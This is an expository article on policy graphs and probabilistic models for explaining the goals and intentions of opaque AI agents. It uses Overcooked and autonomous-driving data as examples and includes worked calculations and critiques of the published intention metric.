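# Probabilistic graphical models for explaining what an AI agent intends, how it plans, and why it acts

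## Explaining an agent from its observed behaviour

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as a cleaning robot, a driving system or a character in a video game. People who use, audit or work beside agents often want to know what an agent is trying to do. The most direct way to find out would be to read the agent's program, but the developer may keep the program private, or it may be a neural network too complex to follow. *Why Interpreting Intent Is Key for Trustworthiness* (Gimenez-Abalos, Oliva-Felipe and colleagues, 2024) calls such agents opaque. An outside observer has only a record of the situations the agent met and what it did in each.

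Explaining an agent from its observed behaviour is part of explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems' behaviour understandable to people. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers on agents that learned by trial and reward. Some of the explanation methods it covers work only on one type of agent. Others treat the agent as a black box and derive explanations from its observed behaviour or from a simpler model that imitates the agent.

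People often guess at an agent's intentions without any formal method. When a cleaning robot stops cleaning and rolls away, an onlooker may suppose that its battery is low and that it is going to recharge. In *Policy Graphs and Intention*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025) consider this habit useful but dangerous, because the guess may rest on a few observations and on what a human would do in the robot's place. They propose testing the guess by computing, from many observations, how often the agent actually achieves the supposed goal.

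### Two cooks in a kitchen

Much of the research uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced this version to study cooperation between AI agents and people. Two cooks move around a small grid kitchen. At each time step, a cook can move up, down, left or right, stay put, or "interact", and the effect of interacting depends on the tile in front of the cook. The cook picks up an onion at an onion dispenser, drops the onion into a pot, or puts down whatever it is holding on an empty counter.

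Three onions fill a pot, and the soup then cooks for 20 time steps. A cook scoops it into a dish and carries it to the serving tile. Each delivery earns both cooks 20 points. Under the basic rules, no earlier step earns any. The cooks cannot stand on the same tile, so they get in each other's way in a cramped kitchen. In some layouts a counter separates them, so one has to pass onions and dishes across it to the other.

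A state is the observer's description of the situation a cook is in at one moment, such as holding a dish and facing a pot of finished soup. A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the cook chooses an action in each state. P(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. If P(interact | holding a dish, facing finished soup) is 0.9, the cook will scoop up the soup nine times out of ten in that state. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states and actions.

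Knowing the rules of a game is not enough to infer what a player intends. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a human player stands near the dish dispenser and a finished soup, while an AI partner faces a pot that still needs onions. The team would do best if the human went back for an onion and the AI delivered the soup. But an onlooker would guess from the human's position that they are about to fetch a dish. An AI that expects its partner to play optimally misses this and goes to get a dish too, so the pot stays unfilled.

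### Goals, actions and outcomes in one graph

The observer's guess is uncertain, and a probabilistic graphical model can represent this uncertainty. *Graphical Models in a Nutshell* (Koller, Friedman and colleagues, 2007) describes these models as combining probabilities with a logical structure that shows which quantities are independent of each other. Each node in the graph represents an uncertain quantity, and the edges show direct dependence.

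Take a model of one cook with three nodes. The goal G is either to serve soup or to fill the pot. The action A is either to take a dish or to take an onion. The outcome O is whether this cook delivers a soup within the next minute. One arrow runs from goal to action and another from action to outcome. Suppose, with numbers made up for the purpose, that the cook has the goal of serving 40% of the time. It takes a dish with probability 0.9 if it means to serve and 0.2 if it means to fill the pot. A delivery follows with probability 0.7 after taking a dish and 0.1 after taking an onion. The probability of any combination is then a product:

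P(G, A, O) = P(G) × P(A|G) × P(O|A)

The probability that the cook means to serve, takes a dish and delivers is therefore 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.252. The four combinations that end in a delivery have probabilities of 0.252, 0.004, 0.084 and 0.048, so the overall probability of a delivery is 0.388. We can also use the model to reason against the direction of the arrows. Seeing the cook take a dish raises the probability that it means to serve from 0.40 to 0.75.

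The model has no arrow directly from goal to outcome. *A Brief Introduction to Graphical Models and Bayesian Networks* explains that a node in this kind of model is independent of its ancestors once its parents are known. We are therefore assuming that once we know which object the cook took, also knowing its goal doesn't help us predict whether a delivery will follow. With this assumption, the model needs five numbers instead of the seven needed for a full table of the eight combinations, and the saving grows quickly as nodes are added. But the assumption may be false. A cook that takes a dish only to clear it out of the way will deliver less often than one that means to serve it, so a model of that cook needs an arrow from goal to outcome.

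Trajectories call for the same multiplication, repeated over time. Starting from state s₀, the probability that the cook does a₀, arrives in s₁, does a₁ and arrives in s₂ is

P(a₀|s₀) × P(s₁|a₀, s₀) × P(a₁|s₁) × P(s₂|a₁, s₁)

If the cook tries to scoop up soup with probability 0.8 and always succeeds, then tries to step right with probability 0.9 and finds the tile free with probability 0.9, the whole sequence has probability 0.8 × 1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.65. The first and third factors describe the agent, and the second and fourth describe the kitchen's response.

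This product relies on the Markov property, meaning that once the current state is known, earlier states don't help predict the next one. Whether that holds depends on how the observer describes the state. For Overcooked, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use a description that records that a full pot is waiting but not how long it has waited. The soup is never ready in the first nineteen steps and always ready at the twentieth, but an observer who counts transitions between the described states will estimate about a 5% chance at every step. That estimate is right on average but wrong at any particular step. The same problem arises when an agent's next move depends on its memory of something the description omits.

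### What the observer cannot see

Observers work from records that are incomplete in various ways. When an agent is opaque, its program, its memory and the reward that shaped it are always missing. Even knowing the reward would not always explain an action. In Overcooked, only deliveries earn points, so a cook gains nothing at the moment it drops an onion into a pot. An observer who knew the scoring would still have to work out what the onion was for.

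Parts of the world may also be out of sight. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler et al., 2025) rebuilds the game so that each cook sees only a limited area around itself and some information is available to only one of them. In one of its kitchens, also used in the experiments in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), one cook knows the recipe and the other has to infer it from the ingredients its partner carries and puts in the pot. An outside observer who sees less than a cook may miss the reason for a detour. If a cook walks past a finished soup that is outside its view, an observer who sees the whole kitchen may wrongly conclude that the cook has no interest in serving.

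Missing time steps cause a different problem because they hide some of the agent's actions. Suppose a camera saves every fifth step. A cook appears empty-handed at the onion dispenser, and in the next saved frame it stands by the pot, which now holds one more onion. The observer cannot count how often the cook chose each action in each state, which is needed to estimate P(a|s). The observer can still count how often one state follows another five steps later, but different step-by-step behaviours can produce the same five-step frequencies. Gaps that fall at random mostly reduce the amount of data. If the camera fails to record the cooks whenever they crowd together, the record leaves out the moments when they block each other, and the frequencies computed from it will be skewed towards smooth cooperation.

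### Causes and purposes

Suppose the record is good and someone asks why the cook scooped up the soup. The answer could be a condition that held before the action, such as "the pot was full", or an end that the action promotes, such as "to serve soup". Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues call explanations by purpose telic, and argue that most explanation methods give only the first kind of answer, by linking an output to features of the input. They point out that a chef who puts a pot on the hob will explain it by saying they are making pasta, not that the pot is full of water or the hob is free.

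Forecasts of an agent's next moves also leave people to infer its goal. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) adds arrows to the Overcooked screen to show a human player where the AI cook will probably go next, such as right, right, then up. The arrows may imply that the cook is taking its ingredient to the pot in the top left corner, but the player has to work that out.

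The psychologist Bertram Malle has studied how people explain behaviour in ordinary talk, and several methods for explaining agents borrow his categories. The reason, according to *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (2024), is that people expect explanations of artificial agents to use the same concepts as explanations of each other. Malle (2000), in *F.EX*, a manual for classifying everyday explanations, begins with whether the speaker regards the behaviour as intentional. If not, the explanation cites a mere cause, as when someone yawns from lack of sleep. For intentional actions there are three modes:

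- Reasons are what the agent had in mind when it formed the intention, chiefly its desires and beliefs. The cook took a dish because it wanted to serve the soup.
- The causal history of reasons is the background that gave rise to those reasons, without the agent having considered it. The cook wants to serve soup because its training rewarded only deliveries.
- Enabling factors take the intention for granted and explain how the action could succeed. The cook managed to serve because its partner had already filled the pot.

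According to *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024), reasons make up about three in four explanations of intentional action.

The same wording can give a reason in one explanation and only a cause in another. *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, Knobe and Nelson, 2007) compares a student who studied all night because she wanted to do well with one who was nervous because she wanted to do well. Wanting to do well is a reason for studying but only a cause of nervousness, since nobody chooses to be nervous. An explainer who gives a reason assumes that the agent was aware of it and that it made the action a sensible choice.

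By that standard, "the pot was full" may be a reason after all. If the cook believed this and acted on it, Malle's rules count the phrase as a belief with "it thought that" left out. Under these rules, the classifier has to judge whether the agent likely had the content in mind at the time, which nobody can check when the agent is opaque. The distinction between reasons and causal history is also less clear for machines. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) classes "this action had the lower cost" as causal history when it explains a planning program's choice. Yet the program compared those costs when it chose, which looks much like having them in mind.

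A model built from outside therefore needs a substitute for knowing what the agent had in mind. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues attribute an intention to an agent when its behaviour shows that it is likely enough to bring about the intended outcome. They grant that some agents may have no explicit intentions, but defend the attribution because it can be useful and can be checked. Such an explanation describes what the agent tends to achieve and leaves open whether anything inside the agent represents the goal.

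### True explanations and understandable ones

Such a claim fails if it is false or of no use to the person who hears it. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that cooperative speakers follow four maxims: what they say should be true (quality), clear (manner), relevant (relation), and no more detailed than the listener needs (quantity). Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues apply these maxims to explanations, concentrating on quality and manner, which they turn into the properties of reliability and interpretability. An explanation is reliable if it is true of the agent, and interpretable if the person who receives it can understand and use it.

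An explanation's reliability and its ease of use often conflict. A complete account of the numbers inside a cook's neural network would be as reliable as an explanation can be, but almost nobody could use it. "It wants to serve soup" is clear to anyone, but in one state that Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues examined, a cook holding a dish in front of finished soup went on to serve only about half the time, so someone who relied on that explanation there would be wrong about half the time. Adding exceptions would make the explanation more accurate but harder to use.

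A true explanation can also leave its listener with a false belief. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) argues that people fill the gaps in an explanation with assumptions based on what they would have thought in a similar situation. A listener who is told only that the pot was full may conclude that the cook meant to serve, when the cook was actually about to move out of its partner's way. Testing an explanation therefore requires both checking it against the agent's record and finding out what people take it to mean.

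### Where the goal comes from

To explain an action by its purpose, a model needs a goal. In some models the observer supplies the goal, in others it is inferred as a hidden variable, and in others it is defined by what the agent's choice depends on.

In a policy graph with intentions, the observer specifies a goal, such as delivering soup. The graph is built from counts of the agent's past behaviour and gives the probability that the agent will fulfil that goal. Bayesian models infer the goal as a hidden variable, like G in the kitchen example. The observer lists the possible goals, and each action the agent takes raises the probability of some and lowers that of others. A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with marked nodes for the agent's decisions and for what it values. In this approach, delivering soup counts as intended if the cook would have acted differently had its action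 made no difference to the delivery. The first two approaches cannot find a goal the observer did not specify. The third requires knowing what the agent would have done in circumstances that may never have occurred, which a record of past behaviour does not show directly.

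## Policy graphs: a model of behaviour built by counting

A policy graph summarises what an agent did in each kind of situation and what happened next. To build one, an observer records the agent at work, describes each moment in a few fixed terms, and counts how often each action and outcome occurred in each situation. This requires no theory of the agent's goals or of how it makes decisions. Because the graph's probabilities come from these counts, the observer can trace each one back to particular moments in the record, which Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues consider one of the method's main strengths.

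In *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment* (2024), Domènech i Vila, Gnatyshak and colleagues define a policy graph as a set of nodes, one for each described state, joined by arrows. Each arrow runs from one state to the next and is labelled with the action taken between them. Two states can have several arrows between them, because different actions may lead to the same result. Arrows for the same action can also run from one state to several others, because an action doesn't always have the same effect.

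### From a recording to a graph

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues watched their Overcooked agents for 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps each. They recommend keeping the raw recording because an observer will need it to describe the states differently later.

A raw Overcooked state includes each cook's coordinates, the direction it faces, what it holds and where every loose object lies. Few moments match exactly, so most raw states would be counted only once. The discretiser therefore replaces each raw state with a short list of predicates. Domènech i Vila and colleagues use ten, each with a few possible values. Four of them are what the cook holds, what its partner holds, the partner's compass direction from the cook, and the state of the pot (empty, waiting for onions, cooking or finished).

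The other six describe the positions of objects without coordinates or distances. Each gives the next action on the quickest route to an object. "Onion: left" means the cook should step left to get an onion, and "onion: interact" means onions are right in front of it. Cooks in different corners of the kitchen can therefore share a state if their next action towards each object is the same.

Counting comes next. Suppose a recording of 10,000 steps contains 500 moments when the cook is holding a dish and facing finished soup. Call this state s. These made-up counts show what the cook did there and which state followed:

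| Action | Next state | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Interact | Holding soup | 380 |
| Interact | Holding a dish, facing an empty pot (the partner took the soup first) | 20 |
| Step right | Holding a dish, facing away from the pot | 75 |
| Stay | No change | 25 |

The rest is division:

- P(s), the share of time the cook spends in this state, is 500/10,000 = 0.05.
- P(a|s), the policy, is 400/500 = 0.80 for interacting, 0.15 for stepping right and 0.05 for staying.
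- P(s'|s,a) describes how the kitchen responds. After the cook interacts, it ends up holding soup with probability 380/400 = 0.95.

The arrow from s to "holding soup" has probability 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76, which is also 380/500. The probabilities on all the arrows leaving s add up to 1.

The counts include the agent's pointless moves as well as its useful ones. In an example node from Domènech i Vila and colleagues, the cook holds a dish and faces the onion dispenser, and the way to the nearest soup is to the right. The cook steps right 80% of the time. The other 20%, it interacts with the dispenser, which does nothing because its hands are full, so the arrow for that action loops back to the same node.

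These estimates are more reliable when they are based on more visits. If the cook interacted on 400 of 500 visits, the estimate is 0.80, and a 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) for the true probability runs from about 0.76 to 0.83. If it interacted on 4 of 5 visits, the estimate is the same, but the interval runs from about 0.38 to 0.96. An action may also not occur in five visits, even if the cook sometimes takes it. A cook that stays put 5% of the time has a 77% chance of never staying put in five visits, and the graph would then have no arrow for staying.

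Even with 500 visits, the interval may be too narrow, because the calculation treats the visits as independent. A cook that waits by the pot for ten steps adds ten visits but perhaps only one decision. Estimates of how the kitchen responds to each action also use smaller samples. The table includes only 75 observations of what happens after a step to the right. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues add that the states most in need of explanation are often rare, so an observer may need a lot of data to say anything about them.

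### The first questions people put to the graphs

This line of work goes back to Hayes and Shah's *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (2017). They wanted people to be able to question the robots they work with, because even a co-worker who can read a robot's control code may not find the relevant part. Their system answered questions about several types of controller, from hand-written rules to neural networks trained by trial and reward. Domènech i Vila and colleagues later adapted the algorithms to Overcooked.

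To answer the question "What will you do when X?", where X can cover many states, the algorithm averages the action probabilities over those states, weighting each state by how often the agent visits it. Suppose X is "holding a dish". The cook spends 5% of its time holding a dish in front of finished soup, where it interacts with probability 0.8, and 15% holding a dish elsewhere, where it interacts with probability 0.1. The probability that it interacts while holding a dish is therefore (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.1) / 0.20, or about 28%. This average is correct for X as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the cook's behaviour differs between the two situations.

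The answer to "When do you do a?" is a list of every state in which a is the most frequent action. For "interact", the list may include a state where the cook is empty-handed, the pot is cooking and the dishes are right in front of the cook. A reader can easily see why a cook would pick up a dish in that state, but the full list can be very long.

To answer "Why did you not do a in state s?", the algorithm looks for similar states in which the agent usually did a, and reports which predicates differ. Domènech i Vila and colleagues asked why a cook holding a dish didn't move up. It usually went left in that state. The algorithm found a similar state in which the cook did move up, where the nearest soup was up instead of left. A person can infer that the cook was heading for the soup. The researchers concede that the output is arguably only information that could help someone give an explanation,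 rather than an explanation in itself.

All three answers use P(a|s), sometimes weighted by P(s), but never P(s'|s,a), so they include only conditions that hold when the agent acts. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues quote an example from Hayes and Shah in which a robot moves north when it is south of a delivery area and has the part. The listener still has to infer that it is delivering the part. The graph has the information for a longer answer, since one can follow its arrows from state to state to see where the agent tends to end up.

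### Who chooses the predicates

Researchers wrote the predicates for the Overcooked graphs by hand. Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025) did the same for driving in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*. They used 830 recorded scenes from nuScenes, a public dataset of city driving. Each scene lasts about twenty seconds, with two frames per second. Their eleven predicates describe such things as the car's speed, its position in the lane, and whether there is a crosswalk or a pedestrian ahead. Thresholds sort the measured speed into stopped, slow, medium or high. The dataset doesn't label the car's actions, so the researchers used further thresholds to decide when it was braking, accelerating or turning. P(brake|s) therefore depends on where they set the threshold for braking.

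Hand-written predicates give nodes that a reader can understand, but writing them takes knowledge and repeated attempts. Montese and colleagues tried several discretisers and kept the one that did best on their measures of explanation quality. According to Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, non-experts can write predicates too but will probably need more rounds of revision. Whoever writes the predicates also risks putting part of the answer into the description. For example, one of the driving predicates gives the car's intended course at the next intersection, which is the kind of thing an explanation of its behaviour should help us find out.

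Software can group the states instead. *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called CAPS (Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summaries). CAPS starts from at most 500 recorded time steps and adds artificial data points spread evenly over the possible values. It then trains a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the measurements, to tell the real points from the artificial ones. Branches that contain mostly real points mark out clusters of similar states, and each cluster becomes a node.

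Cutting the tree higher or lower gives fewer or more clusters. CAPS picks the height that minimises

value error + average policy entropy + λ × number of clusters

The value error is large when the estimated transitions between clusters poorly fit the agent's own estimates of future reward. Policy entropy measures how mixed the agent's actions are within a cluster. The last term penalises large graphs, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. CAPS then estimates the transitions between clusters by counting, as before.

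CAPS adds words only in its last step, when it labels each cluster with the user-supplied predicates that are true in a large enough share of its states. Hayes and Shah's method required a predicate to hold in every state of a group, so a single exception could rule it out. Liu and colleagues compare the two methods on Cartpole, a task in which a moving cart has to balance a pole. For one group of states, the older method produced no description. The CAPS label described the pole as upright, the cart as moving left or right, and the cart's position as left or middle. This is more informative than no description, but it doesn't narrow down the possible states much.

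An advantage of CAPS is that a badly chosen predicate spoils only the labels, not the clusters. Participants in Liu and colleagues' study also read CAPS graphs more accurately than those of two earlier methods. The main drawback is that CAPS needs the agent's value estimates and action probabilities, which the observer of an opaque agent doesn't have. The cluster boundaries can also be hard to justify. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues give the example of a tree that separates "sugar high" from "sugar low" at an arbitrary number. User-supplied labels make the clusters easier to discuss, but a label that is true of most states in a cluster may be false of the rest.

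### When two situations share a node

Any discretiser discards information. This is a problem when the agent's choices depend on the discarded information, because the graph then merges situations in which the agent behaves differently.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary agent at a traffic light. The light is yellow 50% of the time, red 45% and green 5%. The agent earns a reward for going up on green and a penalty for going up on red. It always goes up on green, always goes left on yellow, and on red picks at random between left, right and down. If the only predicate is "the light is red", yellow and green share a node, and the graph shows the agent going up there in 5 cases out of 55, or 9%, although it always goes up on green and never on yellow. If the only predicate is "the light is green", red and yellow share a node instead. This graph is also imperfect,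 but it loses only the agent's preference among several harmless directions.

The driving graphs have a gap of the same kind. The nuScenes map doesn't give the colour of traffic lights, so Montese and colleagues' predicate records only whether a light is facing the car. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the lights are red, and that in a certain described state the car brakes with probability 0.9 at a red light and 0.1 at a green one. The graph will show a braking probability of 0.5. If the car is still in this described state at the next frame, half a second later, the graph gives a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 that it brakes both times. As long as the light doesn't change, the true probability is

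0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41

The Markov property fails here because a car that has just braked is probably facing a red light and will probably brake again, but the graph's calculation ignores the earlier step. The error grows with the length of the sequence. For braking in four frames in a row, the graph gives a probability of 0.06, while the true probability is 0.33.

An observer can look for merged situations by grouping the visits to a node by the preceding state. If the agent acts differently depending on that state, the node's description has left something out. The check can miss merged situations, as it would in the imaginary traffic light example, where the colour at one step doesn't help predict the colour at the next.

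Adding a predicate is the obvious remedy, but it spreads the same data over more states. The ten Overcooked predicates allow 37,324,800 combinations, compared with 933,120 without the two about the partner. A recording of 1,500 episodes has at most 600,000 steps, so it can cover less than 2% of the larger number, although many of the combinations can never occur in the game. Whether the extra detail is worth it depends on the kitchen's layout. Domènech i Vila and colleagues found that the partner's location was crucial in a layout where the cooks have to pass things over a counter, but that most layouts didn't require it.

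### States missing from the record

Users will eventually ask about a state that isn't in the graph. Domènech i Vila and colleagues measure the distance between two states by counting the predicates on which they differ. If a recorded state differs from the missing one in a single predicate, they use its action frequencies. If no recorded state is that close, they don't know what the agent would do, so they treat all actions as equally likely.

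Counting differences treats every predicate as equally important. A cook holding a dish in front of soup should scoop it up if it is finished and wait if it is still cooking. These two states differ in only one predicate, so the method could borrow the wrong behaviour. A difference in the route to the tomatoes counts just as much, even though the kitchens in these experiments serve only onion soup. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest that a distance based on what the predicates mean could give better explanations, but they used the simple count in their experiments.

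### Surrogate agents

A policy graph can also control an agent. At each step, this surrogate agent discretises the raw game state, finds the matching node and picks an action at random according to the frequencies there. In the state from the table above, it would interact 80% of the time, step right 15% of the time and otherwise stay put. If the graph has no node for a state, the agent uses the nearest match or, if there is none, picks a random action.

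Domènech i Vila and colleagues also built greedy surrogates, which always choose the most frequent action. These are easier to follow and omit some of the original agent's pointless moves, such as trying to grab onions with full hands. But they also omit rare actions that matter. If two cooks meet in a narrow corridor and usually try to walk straight on, an occasional step back may be the only way they can pass. In the experiments, greedy surrogates beat the original agents in some kitchens but failed in another, so the researchers recommend random surrogates for explanations.

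The observer builds a surrogate to check the graph. If the surrogate behaves much like the original agent, the description has probably kept what the agent's choices depend on. This check requires access to the game, and it covers only part of the graph. The game itself supplies each next state, so mistakes in P(s'|s,a) don't affect the surrogate's performance.

By 2023, researchers had built surrogates for both single agents and cooperating ones. *Policy graphs in action*, a conference demonstration from that year, presented examples from two environments and an unfinished software library for making the graphs. Saulières, whose survey covers papers up to 2024, found nine methods that approximate an agent's policy with a graph. Later work still builds the graphs by counting. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues attached goals to them, and Montese and colleagues applied these extended graphs to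 recorded driving. In *Explaining Agent Intentions*, Montese (2026) has begun to study how to extract an agent's priorities from its behaviour when it has several intentions at once.

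## Desire and intention as probabilities

Each arrow in a policy graph covers a single step, but a cook may be ten steps from the serving tile. To explain the cook's behaviour in terms of a goal, an observer has to consider many arrows together. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use the term "desire" for a goal that the observer supplies, and measure intention as the probability that the agent will fulfil that desire from a given state.

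### Desires

A desire d is a pair (S_d, a_d), where S_d is a set of described states and a_d is the action that fulfils the desire in any of them. For the desire to serve soup, S_d contains every state in which the cook holds soup and faces the serving tile, and a_d is "interact". The other two desires in the Overcooked experiments are to put an onion into an empty pot and to add an onion to a pot that already has one or two. The researchers treat these two as separate desires because a good cook in a kitchen with several pots would top up a started pot before beginning another.

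In their study of recorded driving, Montese and colleagues let several actions fulfil the same desire. For example, the car can fulfil the desire to let pedestrians cross at a crosswalk by either braking or stopping, and S_d for this desire contains the states in which the car is moving near a crosswalk with pedestrians ahead. They also define unsafe desires, such as driving past a stop sign without braking, to measure how often the car behaves this way.

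A desire in this sense is the observer's hypothesis, which the agent's behaviour may not support. If the behaviour does support it, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues expect the cause to be a rule the developers wrote, the reward they chose or a bias in the training data. The observer also has to express the desire in the graph's predicates. Since the driving data doesn't include the colour of traffic lights, Montese and colleagues had to assume that every light was red. A car that rightly drives through a green light therefore counts as failing to fulfil the desire to stop.

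Some goals are harder to express as a pair of a state and an action. Keeping a pole upright means staying in certain states, and winning a race means crossing a line between two states. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues argue that well-chosen predicates can turn many such goals into an action in a state, but their 2025 paper leaves goals of maintaining a condition to future work.

Two numbers provide a first check on a desire. P(s ∈ S_d), the sum of P(s) over the states in S_d, is the share of time in which the agent has the opportunity to fulfil it. P(a_d | s ∈ S_d) is how often the agent takes that opportunity:

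P(a_d | s ∈ S_d) = Σ P(a_d|s) × P(s) / P(s ∈ S_d), summing over the states in S_d

In one kitchen, a trained cook often put onions in pots but never served, which counts against the hypothesis that it wanted to serve. Such evidence covers only the moments when a single action would fulfil the desire, and a cook spends most of its time fetching and carrying.

### The intention value

The intention value I_d(s) extends the calculation to every state. It is the probability, computed from the graph, that the agent will fulfil desire d starting from state s:

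I_d(s) = Σ P(path) × P(a_d | last state of the path)

The sum runs over all paths that start at s and end in a state in S_d. P(path) is the product of the probabilities along the path, as for the kitchen trajectories. Each path ends the first time the agent fulfils the desire. Otherwise, the sum would give the expected number of fulfilments, which can exceed 1. A path can pass through a state in S_d and continue if the agent does something other than a_d there.

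Here is an example with made-up numbers. In state A, a cook is carrying soup across the kitchen. With probability 0.8, it reaches state B, in front of the serving tile. With probability 0.2, it gets jammed against its partner in a corridor for the rest of the game. In B, the cook serves the soup with probability 0.9 and otherwise returns to A.

The direct path from A has probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The cook may also reach B, wander back once and then serve, with probability 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.0576. Every further return multiplies the probability by 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so the total is

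I(A) = 0.72 / (1 − 0.08) = 0.783

From B, the same reasoning gives I(B) = 0.9 / 0.92 = 0.978.

### Working backwards from the goal

Even this tiny graph has infinitely many paths, so a program can't list them all. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues work backwards from the goal instead:

1. Set the intention value of every state to 0.
2. For each state in S_d, add P(a_d|s) to its value. Call the amount added an increment.
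3. Find the state's parents, meaning the states with an arrow leading to it. Multiply the increment by the probability of moving from the parent to the state, and add the result to the parent's value. If the parent is itself in S_d, leave out transitions by a_d, because these would already have fulfilled the desire.
4. Treat each result as a new increment and pass it on to the parents' parents in the same way. Drop any increment that is smaller than a cut-off, ε.

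The 2024 version of the paper gives 0.0001 as the usual cut-off. In the example, B first receives 0.9. A then receives 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, B receives 0.1 × 0.72 = 0.072, and A receives 0.0576. The calculation stops after eight increments because the next one, about 0.00004, would be below the cut-off. The values are then within 0.0001 of the exact ones.

One can also find the exact values by solving a set of linear equations. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues don't give these, but they follow from the definition. For a state outside S_d, the intention value is the average of the values of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities:

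I(s) = Σ P(s'|s) × I(s')

In a state inside S_d, the agent may fulfil the desire at once or do something else and still fulfil it later:

I(s) = P(a_d|s) + Σ P(a|s) × P(s'|s,a) × I(s'), summing over next states s' and all actions a except a_d

States from which the agent can never fulfil the desire have a value of 0. In the example, I(A) = 0.8 × I(B) and I(B) = 0.9 + 0.1 × I(A), which again gives I(A) ≈ 0.783 and I(B) ≈ 0.978.

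The two methods can disagree badly on larger graphs, because the algorithm applies the cut-off to each increment separately and not to their total. Suppose a cook is waiting with soup in its hands. At each step it has a 10% chance of moving to the serving tile, where it always serves, and otherwise it keeps waiting. It is certain to serve eventually, and if the graph has a single waiting state, the algorithm gives 0.999. Now suppose the observer adds a predicate that splits the waiting state into ten without affecting the cook's behaviour, and the cook moves among these ten at random. The increments get smaller much faster, because each is now shared among ten states. The algorithm drops them after three rounds and gives 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 = 0.271.

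The cook's behaviour hasn't changed, and the equations still give exactly 1. This example is invented, but real policy graphs have many similar states with many arrows between them. An observer who uses the algorithm should therefore either solve the equations or lower the cut-off and check whether the values change.

### When fulfilment is certain

Let us return to the cook carrying soup and change one detail. The jam now clears after a step, and the cook goes back to A. The equation for A becomes

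I(A) = 0.8 × I(B) + 0.2 × I(A)

so I(A) = I(B). Putting this into I(B) = 0.9 + 0.1 × I(A) gives I(B) = 1, and both values are now 1. The cook is as likely as before to get jammed or to wander away from the serving tile, but it now has unlimited chances to try again.

The same thing happens in any finite policy graph where the agent can still fulfil the desire from every state. Choose n large enough that the agent has some chance of fulfilling the desire within n steps, wherever it starts, and let q be the smallest of these chances. The probability that the agent fails for n steps is then at most 1 − q. For k rounds of n steps, it is at most (1 − q)^k, which shrinks towards zero as k grows. Even if q is only 0.01, the probability of failing for 1,000 rounds is at most about 0.00004.

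Under Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues' definition, a cook that chooses its actions at random would have a value of 1 for serving, the same as a cook that heads straight for the serving tile, because it will also serve eventually if it can't get permanently stuck. This is a serious problem for a measure of intention, and they don't discuss it.

The published values are often well below 1. One possible reason is that the agent sometimes can't fulfil the desire at all. In one Overcooked layout, the cook on the left can't reach the pot or the serving tile, so its values for all three desires are 0. The cut-off can also lower the values, as in the waiting example.

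The end of a recording can have a similar effect. Montese and colleagues note that some of their short driving scenes stop in the middle of a manoeuvre, for example while the car is waiting in an intersection. A described state that appears only in the last frame of a scene has no arrows leading out of it, so the graph contains a dead end even though the real car drove on. An observer might also count the end of a scene as a possible outcome of a step. With forty frames per scene, a scene would end about once every forty steps. A car with a one-in-forty chance of changing lanes at each step would then have an intention value of about 0.5 for changing lanes, even if it would always change lanes eventually.

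One published value seems inconsistent with the definition. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues report an intention value of 0.505 for the cook that holds a dish in front of finished soup and serves only about half the time. They explain that it otherwise lets its partner serve. But this cook and its partner averaged 251 points per episode, or more than twelve deliveries in up to 400 steps, and this cook made most of them. If it let its partner take one soup, it would usually serve another soon afterwards. The definition counts that later delivery too, so the true value should be much closer to 1. The cut-off may explain the difference. The researchers' explanation makes sense if only the soup in front of the cook counts, but their formula isn't limited to a particular soup.

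### Adding a deadline or a discount

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe intentions as the desires that we expect an agent to accomplish "(soon)", but the formula doesn't require the agent to accomplish them soon. A summary by HPAI-BSC, the research group that publishes the method's software, also defines intention without a time limit, as the probability that the agent will fulfil a desire "in the future of a given state".

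We can account for time in two simple ways. With a deadline, we include only paths of at most k actions. With a discount, we multiply the value by a number γ, slightly below 1, for every step before the fulfilling action. This is equivalent to assuming that the game ends with probability 1 − γ after each of those steps. The table shows how each rule changes the value at A.

| Rule | The jam is permanent | The jam clears |
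|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.783 | 1 |
| Within two actions | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Within four actions | 0.778 | 0.922 |
| Discount, γ = 0.9 | 0.693 | 0.838 |

With a tight deadline, the cook has no time for a second attempt, so it doesn't matter whether the jam clears. A cook that acts at random would also have a low value under such a deadline, unless it were very close to its goal.

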